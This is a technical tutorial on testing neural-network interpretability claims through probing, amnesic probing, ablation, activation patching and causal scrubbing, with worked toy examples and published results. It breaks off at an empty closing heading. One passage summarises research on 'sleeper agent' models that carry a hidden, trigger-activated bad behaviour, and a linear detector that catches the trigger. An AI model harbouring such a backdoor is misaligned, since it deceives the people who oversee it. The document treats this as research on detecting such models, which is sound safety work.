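# Testing interpretability claims by intervention: ablation, patching, steering and editing

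## What an interpretability claim says, and why decoding a concept does not prove it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Its results are usually claims about the network's internals, such as that a layer represents the sentiment of a review, or that a group of components determines which name completes a sentence. Researchers who make such a claim are expected to test it by changing the network's internal state and checking that its behaviour changes as predicted, because an internal state can correlate with a concept even when the network doesn't use that concept.

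### Basic vocabulary

A trained network has a fixed set of numbers, its weights. While it processes an input it produces further numbers, layer by layer, and these are its activations, which differ from input to input. A component is any part on which a researcher can intervene: a neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, a unit that moves information from one position in the text to another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the components share a workspace. Each position carries a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) called the residual stream, and each layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ does this:

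$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the joint output of the attention heads, $\mathrm{MLP}$ is the output of the layer's block of neurons, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the heads have added their output. Because the stream is a running sum, one can identify what any single component added and subtract it.

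*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Much of the work has therefore moved from neurons to directions in the space of activations. A feature is a property of the input that researchers claim the network represents, often as a direction $\phi$ in that space. The projection $\phi^\top h$ of an activation vector $h$ then measures how strongly the feature is present. The survey treats this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on recorded activations to predict some property of the input, without changing the network.

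Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to be causally relevant to the concept as well as predictive of it, which is a stricter definition than most. A probe alone cannot establish that something is a feature in this sense.

### Four strengths of claim

Suppose a researcher is studying how a language model handles the sentiment of film reviews. The weakest claim is that sentiment is decodable from layer 12, meaning that some classifier can predict the labels correctly from that layer's activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, so that its output would change if the information did. A still stronger and more specific claim is that a named component is necessary for the behaviour, or sufficient for it. The strongest claim is that a proposed mechanism is how the unmodified network produces the behaviour. Researchers call an explanation faithful when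 this last claim is true of it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims with a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. At the first level, association, one only observes whether A goes along with B. At the second, intervention, one changes A to see whether B changes. At the third, counterfactuals, one asks whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input that the model has already processed. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. In the table, $h$ is an activation, $y$ the output, $x_0$ one particular input, and $do$ marks a value that the experimenter sets.

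| Claim | Pearl's level | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | Association | A classifier predicts the concept from $h$ |
| The network uses it | Intervention | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ differs from $p(y)$ when $\tilde h$ alters the concept |
| A component is sufficient | Intervention | Setting the component shifts the output, on average over inputs |
| A component is necessary | Counterfactual | $y_{h \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$: without it, this output would have been different |
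| The mechanism is the network's own | Counterfactual | The above, and no rival mechanism fits the evidence equally well |

Joshi and colleagues put necessity a level above sufficiency, which is debatable. They argue that necessity is a statement about a particular run, and that it needs a model of what stays fixed while the component changes. But a network with fixed weights and no random sampling has little hidden background to reconstruct, so one can run the same input again with the component overwritten and look at the output. The rerun does not settle which replacement value amounts to "without the component", or whether another route through the network could have performed the same function.

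Papers often word their claims more strongly than their methods support. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, annotated mostly by language models, Joshi and colleagues found that about half (53.5%) could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. A more lenient coding gives 47%. In 12.4% of the claims the gap spans two levels, as when a paper reports a probing result with the verb "encodes". Many researchers use that verb to mean only "is decodable from", and Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the figure as evidence that the findings are wrong.

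### Why an accurate probe shows only decodability

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the problem to the experiment's design. A researcher trains the network on its original task, then trains a probe on a different task, predicting a property from the network's stored activations. Measuring the probe's accuracy does not involve the original task, so the accuracy cannot show whether the network uses the property to make its own predictions.

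Suppose a toy network judges film reviews, and its last layer before the output has two activations. One, $a$, is the number of praising words minus the number of complaining ones. The other, $b$, is 1 if the review is in the past tense and 0 otherwise. The output is $3a + 0b$, and a positive output means a good review. A probe for tense is 100% accurate, since $b$ is the tense. For a past-tense review with $a = 2$, the output is 6. Overwriting $a$ with −2 lowers the output to −6, but overwriting $b$ with 0 instead leaves it at 6, because the output does not depend on tense even though the probe decodes it perfectly.

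A probe might find tense even with $b$ gone from the network. Suppose the two tenses are equally common, nine in ten past-tense reviews are complaints, and nine in ten present-tense reviews are praise. A probe that uses only the sign of $a$ then gets the tense right 90% of the time. This case is more misleading because changing $a$ does change the output, so a careless experimenter would conclude that the network relies on tense.

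A probe may also succeed because it has enough capacity to memorise the labels. Belinkov describes a 2019 check in which John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave probes random labels, which a probe could reproduce only by memorising them. Non-linear probes tended to do nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, while linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels. That is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though it would not have helped with the film reviews, where a linear probe finds something that really is there.

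The same thing happens in real networks as in the toy example. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a property such as tense had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from these networks about as well as from networks that needed it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a cleaner case in small models that process nested brackets. Probes recovered nesting depth, a distance variable, and the "top of the stack", which is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket severely reduced it.

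A poor probe score also doesn't prove that a model isn't using an activation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count the objects in an image. At the position that collects information for the final answer, probes reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping in that position's activation from another image did not change the prediction. Middle-layer activations at the objects' positions did influence the count, although probes decoded the total from them poorly. This may be because each object's position holds only its own share of the total.

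### Amnesic probing

The obvious way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove the property and see what changes. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to slightly adjust activations in 2018. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) made removal a general test.

Their procedure starts from an ordinary linear probe. For a property with two values, the probe amounts to a direction $w$, and one can delete from an activation whatever lies along it:

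$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the product $h^\top w$ is 7 and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 2, so $\tilde h = (-0.5,\ 0.5)$. The probe now outputs zero for $\tilde h$. A new probe may still decode the property from another direction, so iterative nullspace projection trains another probe, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. The experimenter then puts the cleaned activation back into the network, which finishes its computation.

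Deleting directions harms a network's performance whatever information those directions contain. Elazar and colleagues therefore ran a control that removed the same number of random directions. A drop in performance counts as evidence that the network uses the property only if it is clearly larger than the drop in the control.

They tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, at the last activation before it predicts a word. BERT gets about 94% of words right when the word itself is visible in the input. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label in brackets.

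| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
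| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The result for coarse part of speech is the convincing one. Random removal lowered accuracy by about four points, while targeted removal lowered it by 32. In a companion experiment, where BERT had to guess hidden words, accuracy fell most on function words: it dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT's guess sometimes changed from "and" to "rotate", or from "of" to "say".

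The 87-point drop in the dependency row is much weaker evidence than it appears. The deletion removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing the same number at random lowered accuracy by 82 points. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the deleted labels and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose above its original level for four of the properties and nearly returned to it for fine part of speech. For dependency labels it recovered only to 74%, so the deletion had removed other information too.

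The network appears not to use phrase boundaries, even though probes find them easily, because removing them does no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy showed no detectable correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.871). With only six points, the test would probably have missed all but a very strong correlation, so the results for individual properties are more informative than the statistic. The phrase-boundary result also applies only from this layer onward. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers instead made its guesses at hidden words slightly worse.

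### Checking the removal

An amnesic result depends on how well the erasure worked. Elazar and colleagues warned that they had removed only what a linear classifier can find, along with anything that correlates with it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure for each problem. Completeness is the degree to which an intervention removes or transforms the property it targets. If the removal is incomplete, a property the model uses can appear unused. Selectivity is the degree to which the intervention leaves other properties alone. Without it, an unused property can appear to be used, as with tense and the film reviews.

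To measure completeness and selectivity, Canby and colleagues train separate "validation" probes on separate data and apply them after the intervention. If the intervention has removed the property, the validation probe should assign equal probability to each possible value. For a property with two values, completeness is $1 - 2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the probe's probabilities and fifty-fifty. A probe that still assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% has $\delta = 0.3$, so completeness is 0.4. Selectivity compares the probe's predictions for some other property before and after the intervention.

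The test case was again BERT, choosing between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". The target was the number of the subject (boy), and the bystander was the number of the nearby noun (keys). At its best setting in the final layer, the projection from amnesic probing scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A method that uses the same classifiers to change the activation to the opposite value, such as from singular to plural, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

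Swapping a value thus looks far more reliable than deleting one, although part of the difference may come from the probes used to validate the edits. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, singular or plural, so the probes were never trained on anything like an activation with number deleted, and their outputs for one may mean little. The network under study also has to process this activation, which no real input would produce.

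*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) studied language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It used examples where the answer depends on two features, how two nouns relate and whether the context reverses the direction of inference. "She owns a poodle" entails "she owns a dog", but negation reverses the direction, so "she owns no dog" entails "she owns no poodle". The main model, a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), answered 79.8% of the examples correctly, and probes found both features.

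Removing the noun relation changed that accuracy by +0.06 points. Removing the context feature changed it by −0.09, and removing both together by +0.32. Then the authors removed the correct answer itself, as if it were one more feature, and accuracy fell by 1.57 points. By the logic of amnesic probing, the network would be using neither of the facts that determine the answer, and hardly the answer. One might suppose that it had found a shortcut around the two features, but a shortcut would still have to deliver an answer to the output layer. (A second model did lose 16.5 points when the answer went, so the failure is not universal.)

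Rozanova and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to dimensionality. A property with two or three values gives few directions to delete, and a high-dimensional activation probably holds the same information many times over. Deleting a few random directions does nothing either, so the random control is uninformative here. They got more sensible results by keeping the probe's directions and deleting all the others. Accuracy then rose steeply as they restored directions for the answer, though for the context feature it did not rise dramatically faster than with random directions.

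This matters for the BERT table, where phrase boundaries are the one apparent case of a property that is decodable but unused. They are two-valued, and removing them took out only 36 and 22 directions. Amnesic probing failed to detect the loss of the answer in the same situation. The near-zero effects for depth and distance in the bracket models come from the same family of test and should be read with the same caution. A drop well beyond the random control is still decent evidence of use if the removal was selective, but the lack of a drop is poor evidence either way.

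### Where probing stands now

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether a closer look at a probe can replace an intervention, using a probe for whether a statement is true. The study breaks the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Switching off features picked with the help of their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off the features closest to the probe's direction. The probe's weights alone therefore did not identify the features the model was using.

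According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, a probe can show that information is present, compare layers and suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by removing the information or swapping activations between inputs. A probe cannot show that the model uses the information, and a low score does not prove that the information is missing. The survey also advises against using probes to judge a model's safety, but accepts them as alarms. Its example is a 2024 Anthropic experiment on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. A simple linear detector, built without examples of the trigger or the behaviour, separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance). It could serve as an alarm whether or not the model used the direction the detector had found.

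## Testing one component by ablation and activation patching

To find out which part of a network produces a behaviour, a researcher can overwrite one component's activation during a run and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. Amnesic probing, by contrast, starts from a property and removes it wherever a classifier finds it. The new activation may be zero, an average, or the component's activation on another input. Researchers call the method ablation when they want to remove information, and activation patching when they copy an activation from one input to another. The terms overlap because a copied activation can also be used to remove information.

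### The procedure

The most studied test case is indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues examined how GPT-2 Small performs this task. GPT-2 Small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once.

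*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual steps. The researcher chooses two similar prompts (one clean, one corrupted), a component such as one head's output at the last word, and a measure of the behaviour. In the example, the corrupted prompt might contain three different names (Alice and Bob go to the store, Charlie gives the milk), which leaves no single right answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores the component's activation. They then run it on the other prompt, replace that component's activation with the stored one, and check how much the measure changes. Repeating this for every head shows where in the network the difference between the two prompts matters.

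The measure is usually the logit difference. A language model gives each possible next word a score, its logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Here

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}),$$

which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. GPT-2 Small averages 3.56 on this task, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it prefers the right name in 99.3% of sentences. A patch that lowers the difference from 3.56 to 1.78 has caused a 50% decrease, and a decrease of more than 100% means that the model now favours the wrong name.

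Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits roughly add up too. Probabilities change less regularly. Raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy doesn't change until a patch changes which answer the model ranks first. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of both names equally. However, a patch into a corrupted run may simply damage the model and lower the wrong answer's logit, which looks like a recovery of the right answer, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

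The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching can find. Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary …") leaves Mary as the right answer but moves that name from first place to second, so patching between these prompts finds components that track position. It misses components that only register that a name should come next. A null result therefore doesn't rule out that a component carries information both prompts share.

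### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

| Ablation | Value written in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component added nothing? |
| Mean | Its average over a reference set | What if it kept what these inputs share and lost what varies? |
| Resampling | Its activation on another input | What if it had processed that input? |

Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. It can also have effects unrelated to the component's function. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that zero-ablating one head in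 the last layer of a small model sometimes raised the correct word's score, even though the head had been adding to that score.

The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set used to compute the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because this is true of all of them, and the model needs that information to do the task. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to keep the grammatical information intact.

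Resampling replaces a component's value with one that the component produces on another input. Causal scrubbing, the subject of the next section, relies on it. The new value may still be inconsistent with the rest of the run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend taking it from a closely matched prompt, because the swap then changes one thing and controls for the others. Rushing and Nanda used random text, which changes nearly all the information the head was carrying.

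### Breaking a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

To test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, researchers copy its activation from a corrupted run into a clean run and check whether the behaviour breaks. To test whether it is sufficient, they copy its clean activation into a corrupted run and check whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda call these tests noising and denoising, and stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if component C needs the outputs of both A and B to produce the answer, corrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, because B is still corrupted.

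| How C works | Corrupt A in a clean run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | The answer breaks | Nothing changes |
| Either A or B is enough | Nothing changes | The answer returns |

Only noising detects A in the first row, and only denoising detects it in the second. Transformers contain examples of each arrangement. A head that depends on an earlier head is a case of "both", and redundant heads are a case of "either".

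A component can also be sufficient in this test without computing the answer by itself. Restoring C alone brings the answer back in both rows because the activation copied from the clean run already contains the results of A and B. A successful restoration identifies a point that the needed information passes through, but most of the computation may have happened earlier.

On the name task, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a variant that replaces only what a head sends along a chosen path, in this case directly to the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference. These "name movers" attend mostly to the indirect object and copy whatever name they attend to. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these two heads lower the logits of the names they attend to.

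### Self-repair

After identifying the three name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated them all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little in the normal run now added the right name to the output. The researchers called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. Someone who had started with this ablation might have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

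Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same compensation in models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for about 70% of the loss, according to Heimersheim and Nanda's summary.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next word. If nothing else responded, ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount, so

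$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the measured output by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that had been removed. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling of the residual stream, and some came from small sets of neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already attributed 39% of the self-repair on the name task to a different source, heads 10.7 and 11.10, whose opposition weakens once the name movers are ablated. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

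### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

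Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the statement under test, $a'$ its activation on the counterpart, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Any replacement value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}.$$

The dose is +1 if the neuron keeps its clean value, −1 if it takes the counterpart's value, and 0 at the midpoint, where it pushes toward neither verdict. Suppose the clean value is $a = 10$ and the counterpart's value is $a' = 2$. Zero ablation gives a dose of $2(0-6)/8 = -1.5$, which pushes the neuron past its value for the opposite verdict rather than only removing the signal. Mean ablation with an average of 6 gives exactly 0, but for a second pair with activations of 10 and 8, the same average gives −3. Resampling from a balanced set of similar statements gives a dose near +1 or near −1, depending on which kind of statement is the donor. Researchers who use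 any of these methods apply a different dose to every prompt without choosing it.

Ahmad and colleagues then set the dose deliberately and measured how much later parts of the network contributed to the correct verdict. These parts were "directions", meaning single neurons or fixed combinations of weights. The contribution roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

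Here "own" is what the direction contributes at dose 0, and $\gamma$ is its fixed response to the core. One neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B has own = −0.33 and $\gamma$ = −0.73 on true statements. In the clean run it contributes −1.06, so it works against the correct verdict. At dose 0 it contributes −0.33, and at −1 it contributes +0.40. The neuron was already counteracting the core before the ablation, and its contribution rose because the ablation removed what it was counteracting. Someone who saw only the clean and ablated runs would mistake this rise for the neuron compensating for the ablation.

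Of 81 directions downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these ("counterweights") and positive for 16 ("relays"). On the name task in GPT-2 Small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were backup name movers. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Of the three heads that didn't follow the law, two barely responded. The third, 11.10, had a curved response, which straightened when the experimenters also controlled 10.7.

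This explains much of the noise in earlier work, since a random donor gives a random dose, but it may not be the only mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues tested the four larger models on a single task with a one-word answer, using directions chosen for their visible connection to words about truth. The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and responses level off beyond that range. The unseen doses they tested, +½ and −½, lie between the fitted points, and interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses better than the fitted line did. The response is therefore smooth and close to linear, but the experiments do not show that it is exactly linear. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. This does not refute the earlier 30%, because swapping in a counterpart's value need not shrink the residual stream as a deletion does. They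 accept that a component with no slope in the clean model could still switch on after an ablation.

Ablating in two stages can expose the compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the main heads first, then ablates the others in turn to see which have become more important. When the true name movers were removed first, the method ranked the known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. Removing random heads that did as much damage instead gave 0.426, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model performs.

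Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argue in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that a patching effect always mixes what passes through the component with interactions that depend on the state of other components, not only backups. They prove that these interactions grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activation, which is another reason to use closely matched prompts.

### Patching a direction, and the illusion it can create

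Since researchers often identify features with directions, they also patch along a direction $v$ of length 1 and leave the rest of the activation $h$ as it was. With $h'$ as the activation on the other input,

$$h^{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v.$$

Researchers can find $v$ with distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until swapping activations along $v$ changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

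*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the network does not use. The paper's toy network multiplies its input $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden activations, then combines these with the weights (0, 2, 1) to get the output. The hidden state is therefore $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$. The first activation varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input through to the output.

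We run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in activations from $x' = 5$. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third activation gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching only the first gives (5, 0, 1), and patching only the second changes nothing, so the output stays at 1 in both cases. We can also patch along the direction halfway between the first and second activations, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$. The projections of the two hidden states on $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt 2$, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is $0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$. The disconnected first activation supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch converts it into a value for the dormant second activation. The output alone therefore can't distinguish this patch from a patch of the true pathway.

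They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The feature was whether the indirect object is the first or the second name, and the layer was the block of neurons in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to matter little for the task. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations cannot affect anything. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction there and another in the residual stream after the layer, then repeated each patch without the disconnected part of the direction. (No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so for that case they removed what the name movers do not read.)

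| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in layer 8's neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of layer 8's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

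Removing the part of the first direction that cannot influence the output takes away most of its effect, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why editing a fact can work in a layer that does not store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They applied the check to the toy network's accepted direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights ignore, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the check even though everyone agrees it is right.

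That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and after rescaling the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy worse. Even with rescaling, the check fails in the toy network. The network has a single output, so its output weights respond to only one direction. Every remainder therefore points the same way, and the suspect direction also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the suspect direction gives 2.6 and does better than the accepted one. The toy network shows how the false positive arises but is too small to test a method for detecting it.

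Their second objection is that the effect in GPT-2 is small. Only 4.2% of predictions flipped, which they read as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage decrease in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the behaviour stays the same. That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name on these sentences, and a 46.7% decrease in the logit difference reduces them to roughly 6 to 1. A single layer that did this in normal operation would be an important part of the mechanism.

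The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about the geometry of the network's representations. One could also say that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is possible but think it unlikely. Their best evidence is that the search still found an effective direction, with an even stronger effect, after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. Since the search can find such a direction without the trained weights, finding one is poor evidence about what the layer learned in training.

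Later work has not produced a general test for telling the two cases apart, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) still treats this as an open problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that looking for abnormally large activations does not work, because the change that such a patch makes is never larger than the natural difference between the two inputs. It also notes an oddity in the accepted result, where the residual-stream direction lowers the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from replacing the entire vector. A search that rewards large effects can exaggerate a direction's effect even when the network does use that direction.

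Learned directions also need testing on new examples. Makelov and colleagues did this for the name task and found that the search overfits when its training sentences contain few names. But in their experiments on factual recall, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return one memorised answer. The search can also fail outright. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of it to look for the carried digit in addition, with about half of the dimensions at the chosen location available to swap. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one model and 12.5% in another. Success on new examples is therefore informative, but the illusory direction in GPT-2 also kept its effect on new sentences. Makelov and colleagues therefore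 advise searching in the residual stream, where no signal at that position can bypass the patch, and then checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

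## Testing a whole explanation by causal scrubbing

An ablation or a patch tests one claim about one component, but an explanation of a behaviour makes many claims at once, for example that three heads matter, that one of them reads the output of another, and that nothing else contributes. Each claim may look nearly right when tested alone, but the errors can add up. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a way to test all the claims together. The researcher states the explanation precisely enough for a program to work out which swaps of activations would be harmless if the explanation were true. The program then makes all those swaps in the same run, and the researcher measures how much of the network's performance remains.

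### From an explanation to a set of swaps

The researcher draws two graphs. One shows the network's computation, with components as nodes and arrows showing which components feed into which. The other shows the explanation, and its nodes are quantities a person can understand. A correspondence assigns each node of the explanation to a node of the network, and every arrow in the explanation must have a counterpart in the network. Any unmatched network node is irrelevant under the explanation.

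In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers and must report whether the first or second is above 3. Its nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, and D combines their outputs. The explanation is that A represents "the first number is above 3", B represents "the second number is above 3", and D represents "at least one of these is true". Under this explanation, C and the third number play no part. Two example inputs are (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4).

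| Activation | Meaning on (5, 6, 7) | Meaning on (8, 0, 4) | Swap allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | Yes |
| B | true | false | No |
| C | none | none | Yes, with any input |
| D | true | true | Yes |

Swapping B would leave the answer the same, since A is true on both inputs. The rule still forbids the swap, because the only test is whether the inputs match on what the node itself is supposed to represent.

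The program starts at the output and works backwards. Suppose it is running the network on (5, 6, 7). D should be true, so the program picks at random another input on which D is true, say (8, 0, 4). From here on, A and B have to match (8, 0, 4) instead of the original input. A needs a first number above 3, which the program might take from (4, 1, 9). The other two numbers that A reads don't matter, so they come from a random input such as (2, 7, 1), and A processes (4, 7, 1). B needs a second number of 3 or less, which comes from another input. C can run on any input. If the explanation is right, the network still outputs "true", the correct answer for (5, 6, 7). Because every activation comes from a real input, each component keeps its usual range of values and loses only the connections that the explanation leaves out.

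According to the explanation, none of these swaps should change the output. Wrongly adding "the third number matters to A" to an explanation would only rule out some swaps, so it would not lower the score. Interchange interventions, part of the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), also include swaps that should change the output, and check that it changes as predicted. A reader suggested adding such swaps to causal scrubbing, but the reply was that they might push the network into states it never normally enters, so even a correct explanation could fail.

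### The score

Redwood summarises the result in one number:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unmodified network, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the swaps. For $L_{\text{random}}$, the researchers shuffle the labels, so that each output is scored against the label of some other input. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means that they raised it as much as shuffling the labels did.

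An explanation can easily get a high score if it isn't specific. For example, one that treats the entire network as a single node that outputs the right answer scores 100% without explaining how the network computes that answer. Researchers therefore need to consider both the score and how specific the explanation is.

### What Redwood found in 2022

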